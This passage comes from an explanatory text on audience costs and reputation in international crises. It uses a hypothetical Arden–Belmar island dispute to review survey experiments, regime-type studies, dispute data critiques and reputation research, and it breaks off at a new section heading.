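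If excuses work this well in practice, they weaken the prime minister's original threat. Belmar has to consider how she would explain a retreat as well as how angry her voters would be without an explanation.

Leaders may hardly need to explain some retreats. A 2019 Duck of Minerva post argued that Americans would think no less of President Trump's competence if he backed away from attacking North Korea, since large majorities wanted no conflict with a nuclear-armed state. It concluded that North Korea's leaders had little reason to believe his threats. This is a prediction about public opinion, and it leaves open whether inconsistency alone would lower his approval. But it identifies a weakness of vignettes about an unnamed invader, in which fighting seems much less reckless than attacking a nuclear-armed state.

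### Party loyalty

Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, tested whether a president's supporters forgive a retreat more readily than his opponents do. Their experiment, run during the 2016 American presidential transition, attributed the empty threat to Barack Obama, Donald Trump or simply "the President". Republicans and Democrats punished Trump about equally. Obama and Trump could both reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was in America's interest, and even Democrats accepted this from Trump.

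Voters can punish a president equally for retreating and still differ in how much they approve of him. Someone who already thinks very little of him may think slightly less, while a loyal supporter may go from strong to mild approval. The experiment measures the size of the drop, and both voters may still vote as they would have anyway.

Trager and Vavreck found that a president's party also strongly affects what the president gains or loses by fighting, and that Democratic presidents in particular can have an incentive to fight a war they won't win. A party known for caution may have more to gain from acting against that reputation. Many experiments would miss such effects. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues, for example, left the leader's party out of their seven-country replication to keep the scenario simple and comparable across countries.

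### From disapproval to lost votes

Everyone in these surveys learns about both the threat and the retreat, and usually no one on the leader's side denies that it was a retreat. The surveys therefore test whether people disapprove of a broken threat when they have been told about it and have every chance to recognise it as one. They can't measure how often people in a real crisis notice a broken threat, recognise it and disapprove.

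Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, found no evidence that presenting a situation as hypothetical substantively changed the results of survey experiments, but adding detail to the story made effects smaller. Real crises come with far more detail than any vignette, so the penalty for an actual retreat is probably smaller than the standard design suggests.

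Most voters also choose a government for reasons unrelated to an island. Suppose the prime minister's retreat would lower approval of her handling of the crisis by 22 points, as in Levy and colleagues' survey. If half of those 22 people in every hundred notice the retreat, and one in five of those who notice change their vote because of it, she loses about two percentage points of the vote. She could lose a close election as a result, but not one she would otherwise win comfortably. The loss would be smaller if many of the people who objected were already planning to vote against her.

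The proportions are invented, and these surveys do little to help estimate the real ones. They measure disapproval shortly after people read the story, but Arden's next election could be three years away. They also don't show whether her party would replace her before then, or whether the opposition could keep the retreat in the news. A survey can establish that a retreat gives her rivals something to use against her, but how much it would help them depends on the country's politics.

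A leader who expects to lose many votes might be careful even if the actual loss would be small. In 2006 Tomz and three students presented nearly the same crisis to 47 members of the British House of Commons and asked how most British voters would react. Of the 27 who read about an empty threat, 59% expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15% of the 20 who read about a prime minister who stayed out.

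The 44-point gap among members of Parliament and the 16-point gap Tomz found among American voters measure different things. The members of Parliament were predicting what a majority would think, while the American survey recorded voters' own opinions. Just under half of the American public disapproved of the empty threat, so a politician who predicted that result perfectly would have said that most voters would not disapprove. With so few participants in the interviews, the true gap among politicians could be anywhere from about 19 to 66 points. Still, the interviews show that politicians who were under no pressure at the time connected empty threats with trouble at home.

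Politicians can also misjudge their voters. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026) compared surveys of American foreign policy elites and the public from 2004 to 2024, and found that the elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. If Arden's prime minister makes the same mistake, she may expect voters to approve if she backs down and keeps the navy in port, and so make a threat she would have avoided had she known how they would react.

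## Political systems and the power to punish leaders

Disapproval can deter a leader from retreating only if the people who disapprove can punish the leader. Arden's voters can vote their prime minister out. Suppose Belmar is a dictatorship whose president answers to nobody, except perhaps a council of generals. Fearon's 1994 article suggested that this difference favours Arden. Elections make it easy to punish a leader, while removing a dictator may take a coup or an uprising. A democratic leader should therefore usually face a higher audience cost, and her threats should be easier to believe.

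An older view held that democracies were bad at making threats. In *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy*, Schultz quotes Quincy Wright, a scholar of war, who thought democracies were "ill-adapted to the successful use of threats" because domestic critics can always cast doubt on the government's will to act.

Elections can also weaken a threat by making war riskier for the leader. In the earlier one-shot game with an audience cost of 50, 80% of possible prime ministers would fight, so Belmar gave way. If voters also punished leaders for wars with heavy losses, adding 20 to every prime minister's loss from war, only 60% would fight. Belmar would then resist two threats in three. A leader whom voters can easily remove therefore doesn't necessarily make more believable threats. That depends on whether voters punish retreats more than wars.

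### What an opposition party reveals

In *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises*, Schultz (1998) proposed another reason to believe democratic threats, one that doesn't require an audience cost. Arden's opposition leader wants the prime minister's job and knows roughly what her admirals know. If a war would go badly, he gains by opposing the threat now and reminding voters of that at the next election. If it would go well, he'd rather support the threat than have opposed a popular success. Belmar can learn from his choice because he has little reason to help the prime minister bluff.

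An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this could make. In the one-shot game with no audience cost, all 100 possible prime ministers made threats, only 30 would have fought, and Belmar always resisted, so war happened 30% of the time. Now suppose the opposition supports 90% of the genuine threats and 10% of the bluffs. It supports 27 genuine threats and 7 bluffs, so 79% of the threats it supports are genuine. This is above Belmar's 71.4% threshold, so Belmar concedes to them. Belmar resists any threat the opposition denounces, because it is almost certainly a bluff. War now happens only when the opposition denounces a genuine threat, which is 3% of the time.

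Schultz describes two ways opposition parties affect a government's threats. In the restraining effect, a government avoids threats that these parties would undermine. In the confirmatory effect, their support makes a threat more credible. To study the restraining effect, he examined four British crises: South Africa in 1899, the Rhineland in 1936, Suez in 1956 and Rhodesia in 1965. In each, the government expected opposition parties to publicly oppose using force and thought this would make it hard to threaten force credibly. To study the confirmatory effect, he examined 56 attempts to deter an attack on another state. Democracies were generally more successful at deterrence than other governments, especially when all the major opposition parties backed the threat.

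The argument depends on the opposition being willing to oppose a threat. An opposition leader who also cares about the national interest may worry that if he calls for peace, Belmar will conclude that Arden won't fight and will offer worse terms, so he may support the threat whatever he thinks of it. If the opposition in the example supported 90% of bluffs as well as 90% of genuine threats, its support would leave the chance of a fight at 30%, and Belmar would ignore that support.

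Oppositions seem to support most threats. Gibler and Hutchison (2011), in *Territorial Issues, Audience Costs, and the Democratic Peace*, note that Schultz found dissent in only 5 of 31 cases in which a democracy made a deterrent threat. They also report that when another state targeted a democracy in a territorial dispute, the opposition backed the government in 24 of 34 cases. Oppositions may rally round the government automatically, but Schultz would also expect dissent to be rare if governments avoid making threats that the opposition would attack.

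### Which threats meet resistance

Most of the statistical evidence comes from the Militarized Interstate Dispute data set, a list of occasions since 1816 when one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. Partell and Palmer (1999) used it in *Audience costs and interstate crises* to test Fearon's predictions about who prevails. The results generally supported his model, but contrary to it, relative military strength also affected the outcome. Limits on a chief executive's power predicted outcomes even better than democracy did, an early hint that something other than elections might hold leaders to account.

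However, in their sample of 1,463 disputes, the initiator backed down in only 38 and the target in 85, so there are few cases from which to learn which states back down.

Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, examined whether the target of a dispute responded to the initiator with any military action of its own. Targets don't respond this way in roughly half of all disputes. Schultz reasoned that targets should resist democracies more often if elections mainly make war riskier for leaders, and less often if democratic politics mainly makes threats more informative.

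He tested this on 1,654 disputes from 1816 to 1980, controlling for factors such as the issue in dispute and whether the two states were neighbours, allies or major powers. When the initiator was a democracy, the estimated chance of a military response was lower by almost a quarter. Being a democracy made about as much difference as being a major power rather than a minor one.

The finding was statistically significant only when Schultz left out disputes that took place during the two world wars. It also fits both Fearon's explanation and Schultz's own, because higher audience costs and an outspoken opposition should both reduce resistance. Schultz tested a third explanation, that democracies pick on states that are unlikely to respond, and tentatively ruled it out.

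### Dictators who can lose their jobs

Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argues that earlier studies lumped together very different dictatorships. Most autocrats need the support of officers, party officials or relatives, who can act as an audience much as voters do. Weeks sets three conditions for this audience to make a leader's threats credible. The insiders must be able and willing to act together against the leader, they must think worse of a leader who threatens and retreats than of one who never threatened, and foreign governments must be able to see that the leader could fall.

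The first condition depends on trust. Suppose two of Belmar's generals would each gain 10 if they removed the president together, but a general who moves alone loses 100, because he will be shot. Each should move only if he is more than 91% sure that the other will too. If the secret police report to the president, even asking the other general is dangerous. If the police report to the council, the generals can talk safely, and neither has any reason to lie. But if the president's fall would end the generals' own careers, they have nothing to gain from removing him, however much they trust each other.

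Insiders who could coordinate removed the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. He had no police force of his own, and the plotters waited until they had the support of the KGB and of majorities in the party's main bodies. Nearly all the top officials kept their posts afterwards. Members of Argentina's military junta removed three heads of government between 1976 and 1983. By contrast, the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie raised many of his ministers from obscurity, so they stood to lose their positions if he fell. Kim Il Sung of North Korea once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo.

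Money doesn't necessarily protect a leader from punishment for backing down, because a president who has to buy back his generals' loyalty after a retreat has still incurred an audience cost.

The requirement that foreigners can see the leader's vulnerability is modest. Belmar's rivals need to know only that its generals could remove the president, not what the generals think about the island. London newspapers, for example, reported on Khrushchev's political troubles before and after the Cuban missile crisis. A new democracy may not meet this requirement because nobody yet knows whether its leaders will obey the constitution.

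Weeks sorted governments by these criteria, using the political scientist Barbara Geddes's classification of dictatorships, and studied disputes from 1946 to 1999. The table's last column gives the estimated chance that a target would respond militarily in a dispute over policy, with other conditions held at typical values.

| Challenger's government | Can insiders or voters remove the leader? | Can foreigners judge this? | Chance of a military response |
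|---|---|---|---|
| Stable democracy | Yes | Yes | About 27% |
| Single-party regime | Yes | Yes | About 27% |
| Monarchy run by a ruling family | Yes | Yes | About 27% |
| Military regime | Yes | Yes | About 37% |
| New democracy | Sometimes | Not reliably | 44% |
| Personal dictatorship | Rarely | Yes | 48% |

Targets also resisted unstable autocracies significantly more often than stable democracies. Monarchs who rule without their families, such as the last Shah of Iran, should resemble personal dictators. Targets resisted these monarchs somewhat more often, but the difference could have been due to chance.

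The results for single-party regimes fit poorly with Schultz's theory, because these governments usually ban public opposition, yet their threats meet little resistance. The results also suggest that the apparent democratic advantage came largely from comparing democracies with a group that included personal dictators and unstable regimes. The evidence on military regimes is weaker. Weeks couldn't statistically distinguish them from democracies, but their estimate is ten points higher, so the data don't show that the two are equally credible.

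Targets may also resist personal dictators because such rulers often weaken their armies to prevent coups, or keep them at home to control the population, and either would make war less attractive to the ruler. Weeks replies that measures of military strength didn't predict resistance among the other regimes, and that rulers who are safe from their own elites should care less about the human costs of war. The second point is speculative, since a dictator who needs his soldiers in the capital might be very reluctant to send them abroad.

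Weeks's condition that insiders object to empty threats also needs more evidence. She sees no theoretical reason for generals to care less than voters about their country's credibility or their leader's competence, but the direct evidence she cites is Tomz's survey of ordinary Americans. She acknowledges that researchers know little about what autocratic elites want. Some juntas might despise a president who backed down, while others might be relieved that he hadn't risked their army.

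Uzonyi, Souva and Golder (2012), in *Domestic Institutions and Credible Signals*, tried to measure the power to punish leaders without sorting regimes into types. Their measure combines the availability of alternative rulers with the difficulty of mobilising against the current one, so it can vary among autocracies as well as between more and less democratic countries. Their tests, which accounted for leaders choosing which disputes to enter, supported the measure.

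### How voters find out

Belmar's generals will know if their president breaks a threat, but Arden's voters, most of whom have never thought about the island, need somebody to tell them if their leader does. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs therefore require an effective and independent press. A leader who controls the news can back down more freely at home, but she can no longer persuade foreign governments that she is bound by her threats.

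Slantchev reaches a similar conclusion by asking whom voters should believe. The prime minister will always say that her policy was sound, and the opposition may call it a disaster whatever happened. In his model, what politicians say can generate audience costs only in partly democratic regimes, and only under fairly restrictive conditions. Media reports may be inaccurate or biased, but the media aren't running for office, so a protected press can help voters in a full democracy judge the policy. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* likewise finds that press freedom matters in addition to regime type.

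In *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places* (2014), Potter and Baum add that the press needs informants. Opposition parties can expose a leader's blunders, and more parties mean more potential whistleblowers, but only voters with access to mass media will hear them. Potter and Baum tested this on disputes from 1965 to 1999. They measured opposition by the effective number of parties in parliament, which gives more weight to larger parties, and media access by the number of televisions per thousand people.

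Targets responded militarily to states with many parties less often as television ownership rose, but television made no difference for states with few parties. When few people had televisions, targets treated both kinds of state alike. Richer countries have more televisions, so wealth might explain part of the effect, but wealth alone wouldn't explain why the pattern appears only in states with many parties.

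This is consistent with Weeks's finding that dictatorships with censored newspapers can make credible threats, because a small audience of insiders has other ways to learn what happened. But it means that a democracy with one dominant party and weak media might have no one to punish a prime minister who retreats, because the voters who could remove her wouldn't hear about it and her colleagues, who would, might have no reason to remove her.

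### What the dispute data leave out

Schultz, Weeks, and Potter and Baum all treat the lack of a military response as a sign that the target believed the threat. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser challenged this in 2012. They found that the standard data sets contain few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind, and that the recorded outcomes don't properly measure whether a threat worked.

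For example, suppose Belmar's coastguard seizes an Arden trawler, and Arden sends a diplomatic protest. The dispute data could record the seizure as a use of force that met no military response. In a study of credibility, that would look like a success for Belmar, although Belmar made no threat and Arden conceded nothing.

Downes and Sechser instead used a data set of more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. A state makes a compellent threat to get its target to do something, such as withdraw its troops, and a deterrent threat to keep its target from acting. They found that threats from democracies were no more successful than threats from other states.

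This is a serious problem for the claim of a democratic advantage, and also for Weeks's rankings, which rest on the same measure of resistance as Schultz's. But an equal success rate needn't mean equal credibility. If a democracy knows its threats are more believable, it may demand more, and larger demands are harder to accept. A democracy that won half its disputes over provinces would have the same success rate as a dictatorship that won half its disputes over fishing permits. The result also doesn't cover deterrent threats, where Schultz found that the opposition's support mattered.

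Gibler and Hutchison found other faults in the dispute data. When two armies clash, the coding rules count the dispute as one in which the target responded, however credible the initiator was. Non-democracies were among the initiators in 353 of 451 such clashes, which makes democratic threats look more effective by comparison. Nearly all wars also count as disputes with a response. Some occupations met no response because nobody noticed them. In 1854, for example, Venezuela held a Dutch island for months before the Netherlands found out.

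When Gibler and Hutchison controlled for the type of action the initiator took, the democratic advantage was no longer statistically significant. This correction may go too far, because the data record the initiator's most hostile action in the whole dispute, which may have come after the target's response. If a democracy's threat persuades the target not to fight, there won't be a clash, so controlling for clashes could hide some of the democratic advantage.

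Gibler and Hutchison mainly argue that a threat's success depends on what the states are fighting over. People care intensely about their homeland, so a government whose territory is under threat may have to resist even if it fully believes the threat. Democracies tend to have settled borders and so make few territorial challenges, which would make their threats look unusually persuasive. When Gibler and Hutchison separated territorial disputes from the rest, democracies kept an advantage in disputes over other issues but had none over territory.

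More detailed data from 1993 to 2001 showed a similar pattern. Democracies were generally less likely than other challengers to back down against autocracies, as Fearon predicted, but they backed down in 12 of the 17 disputes in which they challenged autocracies over territory. Seventeen cases are very few, and Gibler and Hutchison also count a challenger as backing down if it reduced its hostility before a stalemate or compromise. Still, Arden and Belmar are disputing an island, and Arden's elections would probably help least in a territorial dispute.

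### Letting crowds onto the streets

An autocrat who can't show resolve by risking defeat in an election may be able to do so through protests. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that authoritarian governments can signal their intentions by allowing or stopping protests against a foreign country. If Belmar's president lets thousands of people march to Arden's embassy, he takes an immediate risk that the march will get out of hand, which resembles a sunk cost. He also ties his hands by making a later concession more dangerous, because the protesters could turn on him.

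*Powerful Patriots*, Weiss's book on China's handling of nationalist protests from 1978 to 2012, explains that stopping a protest also sends a signal, because it shows that the government is willing to anger its own nationalists to keep a settlement possible.

Weiss's 2013 article compares two crises between China and the United States. In 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, China's government allowed large anti-American protests. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided, it prevented similar protests. Weiss concludes that these decisions significantly affected how foreign observers understood China's intentions. However, bombing an embassy is a graver matter than a collision in the air, so Americans might have expected a harder line in 1999 even without the protests.

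Slantchev doubted the anti-Japanese demonstrations as a signal because China's government could hardly let them continue for long. Weiss's theory draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, since protests would reveal nothing if they posed no danger to the government. Both can be right, because a march may show that the president cares enough about the island to take a risk this week without committing him to anything next month. It also matters whether Arden thinks the marchers came of their own accord, because the president has risked very little if the police bused them in and can send them home.

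### Disapproval without a vote

Surveys suggest that citizens of autocracies also dislike empty threats. *Authoritarian audiences, rhetoric, and propaganda in international crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments in China, one about a hypothetical crisis and one that reminded people of selected recent events. Respondents disapproved more when the government did nothing after explicitly threatening force.

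But Weiss and Dafoe also found that vague threats won public approval even when the government did not act on them. An autocrat can therefore gain by talking tough at home, as long as he avoids saying exactly what he will do. Approval also rose when the government presented restraint now as the way to succeed later, or when people were reminded of a shared history of injustice by foreign powers. A government that controls the news can repeat such messages with little contradiction. Arden should therefore focus on the specific promises of Belmar's president and discount his vaguer statements.

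Weeks expects audience costs to be weakest in personal dictatorships such as Russia. Smetana (2025), in *Microfoundations of domestic audience costs in nondemocratic regimes*, ran a survey experiment there and found that Russians' answers were also consistent with audience cost theory. But the effect was significantly stronger among opponents of the leadership than among its supporters.

A ruler who depends on his supporters can often ignore people who already oppose him, so if Russia's leadership loses approval mainly among its opponents, a retreat may change very little. In the American experiment by Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, by contrast, Republicans and Democrats punished Trump about equally for an empty threat. The difference between Russian supporters and opponents could be partly an illusion, because some Russians who call themselves supporters may be hiding their views from the interviewer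 and would hide their anger about a retreat as well.

Neither survey contradicts Weeks, because disapproval is only one of her conditions. A survey of the public doesn't show whether anyone can act on that disapproval, and it usually leaves out the few hundred people who could remove the leader in a closed regime.

Even a small increase in the risk of removal might be enough to worry an autocrat, because losing office can be much worse for him than for a democratic leader. Suppose Belmar's president would be imprisoned or killed if he fell, making the loss of office ten times as bad for him as for Arden's prime minister. A retreat that raised his chance of losing office by 1 percentage point would then give him the same expected loss as a 10-point increase would give her. Foreign governments would find such a small change hard to detect, though, and an audience cost that Arden can't see won't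 make his threats more believable.

Public anger could raise that chance by helping insiders to coordinate. Each of the two generals in the earlier example needs to be more than 91% sure that the other will move. They may not dare to ask each other, but if angry crowds fill the capital after a retreat, each can see that the president is in trouble and guess that the other has noticed too. The president has good reason to prevent this by censoring news of the retreat. If Arden expects him to succeed, it has less reason to believe his threats.

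## How a record of past threats and retreats affects later crises

Suppose Belmar's president threatens Arden, backs down, and censors the news so that nobody in Belmar finds out. Arden's government and others in the region still know he backed down. They may demand more from him in the next dispute or take his next threat less seriously. A retreat can therefore harm a leader even if no one at home objects, and a leader who foresees this has a reason not to bluff.

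### Resolve and honesty

A state's past conduct can give it two kinds of reputation among other governments. A reputation for resolve is their belief that the state or its leader will stand firm. A reputation for honesty is their belief that the state or its leader means what it says. If Arden's prime minister silently lets Belmar take the island, foreign governments may expect her to give up the next one too. But they have no new reason to doubt her word, because she never said she would defend the island.

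| What Arden does | Reputation for resolve | Reputation for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing and concedes | Falls | Unchanged |
| Threatens to fight, then concedes | Falls | Falls |
| Threatens to fight, then fights | Rises | Rises |
| Promises to stay out, then fights | Rises | Falls |

The audience cost abroad is the harm to Arden's reputation for honesty, plus any further harm to its reputation for resolve because the prime minister made a threat before conceding. It excludes the harm Arden's reputation for resolve would have suffered if the prime minister had conceded without making a threat.

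### What a concession reveals

The one-shot game shows how conceding can harm a reputation for resolve. War was worth 50 − *k* to Arden, where *k* was equally likely to be anything from 20 to 120. Suppose the prime minister lets Belmar take the island without protest. She would have fought if *k* were below 50, so every government now knows that *k* is above 50.

A year later a third state, Corran, lands crews on another island, and she makes a public threat with an audience cost of 30. She will carry it out if *k* is below 80. Before the first dispute, Corran would have put the chance of that at 60%. Now it puts the chance at 43%, because the remaining range runs from 50 to 120 and only 30 of those 70 points lie below 80. If she had fought Belmar, Corran would be certain that she would fight again.

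This assumes that *k* is the same in both disputes. If Arden cared much more about the second island, or had a new navy, Corran would learn less from the first dispute. It also assumes that the prime minister didn't consider how her choice would affect later disputes. With a *k* of 60, she would lose 10 by fighting Belmar, but might fight anyway to make Corran think her *k* was below 50.

Economists studied this temptation in the "chain-store paradox", about a chain that threatens price wars against new competitors. As Treisman (2004) recounts in *Rational Appeasement*, Reinhard Selten showed that if everyone knows the chain's payoffs and it operates in a limited number of markets, it never fights. It has no one left to deter in the last market, so it gives way there, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier market in turn. Later models added a small chance that the chain enjoys price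 wars. Even a chain that dislikes them may then fight early competitors so that later ones remain unsure which kind of chain they face.

Tingley and Walter, in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, had volunteers play a similar game for money in a laboratory. The volunteers generally built reputations and gained from doing so, although some didn't respond to the incentive as the theory predicted.

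### Why a state might keep its word

A reputation for honesty can matter even when past conduct reveals nothing about resolve. *The Might of the Pen* (Sartori 2002) models diplomacy as cheap talk between states that meet repeatedly in different situations. As Treisman notes, Sartori assumes that the states' characteristics change at random between disputes, which rules out a reputation for resolve. A state caught bluffing still finds it harder to communicate and is less likely to get what it wants in the near future.

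Suppose one in ten of Arden's disputes is over something worth 100, for which it would fight. If Arden has a clean record, its opponent believes the threat and gives way, so Arden gets the full 100. If Arden has a damaged record, the opponent resists and Arden has to fight, which is worth only 50. Arden therefore gets an average of 5 less per dispute with a damaged record.

Today's dispute is over a fishing quota worth 20, for which Arden would not fight. The prime minister can bluff and win the quota, but the bluff will come to light soon afterwards. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much she cares about the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss in the next dispute counts for 90% as much as the same loss today, a loss in the one after that for 81%, and so on. For a discount factor δ, a permanent loss of 5 per dispute is worth

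5δ + 5δ² + 5δ³ + … = 5δ/(1 − δ).

| Discount factor | How long others remember | Value of the future loss | Does a bluff for 20 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Permanently | 45 | No |
| 0.75 | Permanently | 15 | Yes |
| 0.9 | Four disputes | 15.5 | Yes |

If others remember the bluff permanently, it stops being worthwhile once the discount factor is above 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.9, they have to remember it for at least six disputes to make it not worthwhile. A successful bluff may also never be discovered. If others remembered permanently but discovered only 40% of bluffs, the expected loss at the same discount factor would be 18, and bluffing would be worthwhile again.

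Other governments can stop believing Arden without being angry with it. While Arden's record is damaged, another bluff would do the record little more harm, so Arden has little reason not to bluff and other governments are right to doubt its threats. But this reasoning holds only if governments expect each other to take records into account. If Belmar and Corran ignored Arden's past and disbelieved all its threats, Arden would gain nothing by being honest.

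Treisman points out that a state in Sartori's model may give way to an adversary to protect its reputation for honesty. If the state admits that it won't fight for a fishing quota, for example, its threats are more believable when it is willing to fight. Someone concerned only with a reputation for resolve would see the same concession as a mistake.

### Whose record it is

In *Honest Threats*, Guisinger and Smith (2002) also argue that leaders keep their word so that others will believe them in later crises. Guisinger and Smith compare a record that belongs to the whole country with one that belongs to an individual leader.

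In the example, suppose the prime minister cares only about disputes she will face in office, and has a five in six chance of staying in office from each dispute to the next. If the country's discount factor is 0.9, hers is 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75. Permanent damage to the record is a loss of 45 for the country but only 15 for her, so she bluffs for the quota against her voters' interests.

If foreign governments blame her personally, voters can recover that 45 by replacing her. They should do so unless they expect her successor to be worse by more than 45 in other ways. Unlike the citizens in Slantchev's objection, these voters have a reason to punish her after a retreat, because dismissing her restores the country's ability to make believable threats. A prime minister who values her job will foresee this and may decide not to bluff. Guisinger and Smith accordingly find that diplomacy works better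 when leaders are accountable at home.

Voters have more reason to dismiss a leader the more the bad reputation attaches to her rather than to the country.

### When conceding makes sense

The chain-store argument seems to imply that a state with many potential rivals should never give way to one of them. Treisman argues that this conclusion overlooks the limits on a state's resources, since fighting one rival may show resolve but use up the forces that deter the others.

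Suppose Arden has ten warships and would lose six of them fighting Belmar for the island. Corran wants Arden's main port and will attack if Arden has fewer than eight ships. If Arden fights for the island, Corran will learn that Arden is determined but will attack anyway, because Arden will have only four ships left. If Arden concedes the island, it keeps all ten ships and the port. Corran learns little about Arden's resolve from the concession, because even a very determined government would have made it.

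In Treisman's models of a central power facing two challengers in turn, appeasement is the only equilibrium outcome when the stakes are very high or very low, or when fighting is very costly. He defines appeasement as unilateral concessions to avoid or delay conflict, so his argument doesn't require the other side to offer anything in return or become friendlier. It wouldn't justify conceding to an enemy that intends to destroy the state in one blow.

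Treisman finds the same reasoning in older writers. Machiavelli warned that yielding to threats invites more of them, but limited the warning to a state with only one enemy. In Thucydides, Pericles urged the Athenians to abandon their land to the Spartans, because Athens's colonies would revolt if it had too few troops left to send against them. Treisman thinks imperial Britain slowed its decline by conceding selectively, while Spain under Philip IV sped up its own by fighting for its reputation. These cases illustrate the theory more than they test it, since the two empires differed in many other ways.

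None of this gives Arden a reason to threaten Belmar before conceding. If the prime minister has already decided to save her ships for the port, a public threat over the island would risk her reputation for honesty, and she would gain nothing if Belmar called her bluff.

### What later opponents need to know

A broken threat can affect a later dispute only if the new opponent knows about it. If only Belmar knows that Arden bluffed, and Belmar is the opponent in a third of Arden's later disputes, a permanent loss worth 45 falls to 15, too little to deter a bluff to gain 20. Governments can also keep a retreat out of the public record by conceding in secret.

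The threat also has to be clear enough for others to tell whether the leader kept her word. Vague language protects her record but makes the threat less informative.

Even when a threat is clear, observers may interpret the retreat differently, with one seeing a compromise as weakness and another seeing it as good judgment. A defeat can also leave a good impression. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo point out in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that Egypt lost the 1973 war against Israel militarily but showed great resolve by fighting a stronger opponent.

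Finally, the new opponent has to believe that the earlier threat and retreat indicate how the people it now faces will act. After Stalin's death, the Soviet leadership began a campaign to discredit him. American officials wondered whether the new leaders hoped to gain respectability abroad through "a complete break with the past". A new prime minister in Arden could similarly blame an abandoned threat on her predecessor.

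How often disputes occur also matters, because people forget. Suppose the harm from a bluff fades by a tenth of its original size each year after the first, and Arden has a dispute every three years. The harm would be 80% of its original size in the next dispute, 50% in the one after and 20% in the third. With a discount factor of 0.9 per dispute, the total loss comes to only about 6. A state that rarely gets into disputes therefore loses little when other states remember its bluff, even if they remember it for years.

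### The case against reputation

Leaders clearly worry about their reputations, but it is less clear whether they judge other leaders by past conduct. In a 1977 study of crisis bargaining, Snyder and Diesing found "massive evidence" that statesmen believe others draw conclusions about them from their past behavior, but little evidence that statesmen draw such conclusions about others.

In *Reputation and international politics*, Mercer explains this with social psychology and tests his explanation on a series of crises before the First World War. He argues that people attribute behaviour they dislike to someone's character and behaviour they like to the circumstances. When Arden retreats, Belmar is pleased and concludes that Arden was in a difficult position rather than that it is weak. When Arden stands firm, Belmar is displeased and concludes that Arden is stubborn. An adversary can therefore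 acquire a reputation for resolve but not for lacking it, and Mercer concludes that reputation isn't worth fighting for.

A retreat can still matter in later crises even if a rival attributes it to circumstances. If Belmar thinks Arden gave way because Arden's fleet was old, it can expect Arden to give way again until Arden builds new ships.

Daryl Press looked for evidence that reputation influenced Nazi decisions before the Second World War and American decisions during the Cold War. By Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's summary, he found that neither country's leaders predicted their opponents' behaviour from whether those opponents had backed down in earlier crises. Press concluded that leaders judge whether a threat is credible by the opponent's military power and its interests in the current dispute. Ted Hopf found that Soviet leaders drew no lessons about Europe or East Asia from American conduct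 in less important regions.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think this research looked for the effects of reputation in the wrong place. If Arden gives up one island, Belmar may conclude that Arden doesn't care much about islands. In the next crisis, Belmar's advisers may say that Arden has little at stake without mentioning the island. A historian reading the minutes would then attribute their prediction to Arden's interests, although it came from Arden's past conduct. Reputation should also affect whether a state starts a crisis more than how it acts during one, when it has newer information.

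Before Argentina invaded the Falklands in 1982, its foreign minister inferred from Suez in 1956 and from Rhodesia that Britain would negotiate over a colonial question instead of fighting. After the invasion, Argentine representatives kept saying that Britain didn't value the islands enough to fight for them, but they hardly mentioned its past conduct. A study restricted to the weeks after the invasion would have missed the influence of that record. Britain did fight, which shows that an adversary can act on a reputation that is a poor guide to what a state will do.

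According to *What American Credibility Myth?* (War on the Rocks), Saddam Hussein also noticed that American forces left Lebanon after some marines were killed, and later American decisions strengthened his belief that the United States wouldn't accept heavy casualties to remove him. *When the World's at Stake* (War on the Rocks) objects that before the 2003 invasion he fully believed the Americans would act against him and still refused to give in. Both accounts may be right, because he could have expected an attack while doubting that the Americans would endure a long fight for Baghdad, and a leader who believes a threat may still choose not to comply.

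### What happened to states that gave way

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used disputes from 1816 to 2001 to test whether states that had recently yielded without using force were more likely to face a new challenge. In their measure, the harm from yielding was greatest in the following year and faded to nothing over a decade. They controlled for military strength, alliances, distance and political system. They also controlled for how many disputes the state had recently been in, because a state in many disputes has more opportunities both to yield and to face challenges.

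| Past conduct | Estimated effect on new challenges |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, all challengers | More than twice as likely |
| Yielded last year, leaving out the state it yielded to | About 60% more likely |
| Yielded last year over territory | New territorial challenge more than 15 times as likely |
| Fought and won last year | About a third less likely |

(The comparison in each row is with a state that had no such outcome in the previous ten years.)

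A state may yield because it is weak or in decline, and other states may challenge it for the same reason. The controls for military strength only partly deal with this. The main result held in a test that compared each pair of states with itself over time, which accounts for lasting differences between pairs but not for a recent decline. Most pairs of states have no dispute in a typical year, so even a doubled risk is usually small.

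The 60% figure is the best evidence that third parties were watching, because it leaves out the rival that had already won a concession. The territorial figure is harder to interpret, because a state that wins part of a disputed province may come back for the rest whatever it thinks of its opponent's character. Yielding over other issues had a much smaller effect on later territorial challenges, and that effect could be due to chance. This fits a limited kind of reputation, in which others learn most about disputes that resemble the last one. It also counts against the broad view, associated with Schelling, that giving way in any dispute invites challenges in all others.

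Earlier statistical work produced mixed results. Paul Huth and his co-authors repeatedly found that states that had been conciliatory fared worse in later crises with the same opponent, but they often found the same for states that had bullied their opponents. Vesna Danilovic found that a major power's interests were a better predictor than its reputation of whether it could protect others.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data also can't be used to measure the size of an audience cost. The researchers count a state as having yielded whether or not it had first promised to stand firm, so their estimates combine broken threats with concessions that followed no threat. To isolate the harm from a broken threat, researchers would have to compare states that threatened and gave way with similar states that gave way without threatening.

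### Leader or country

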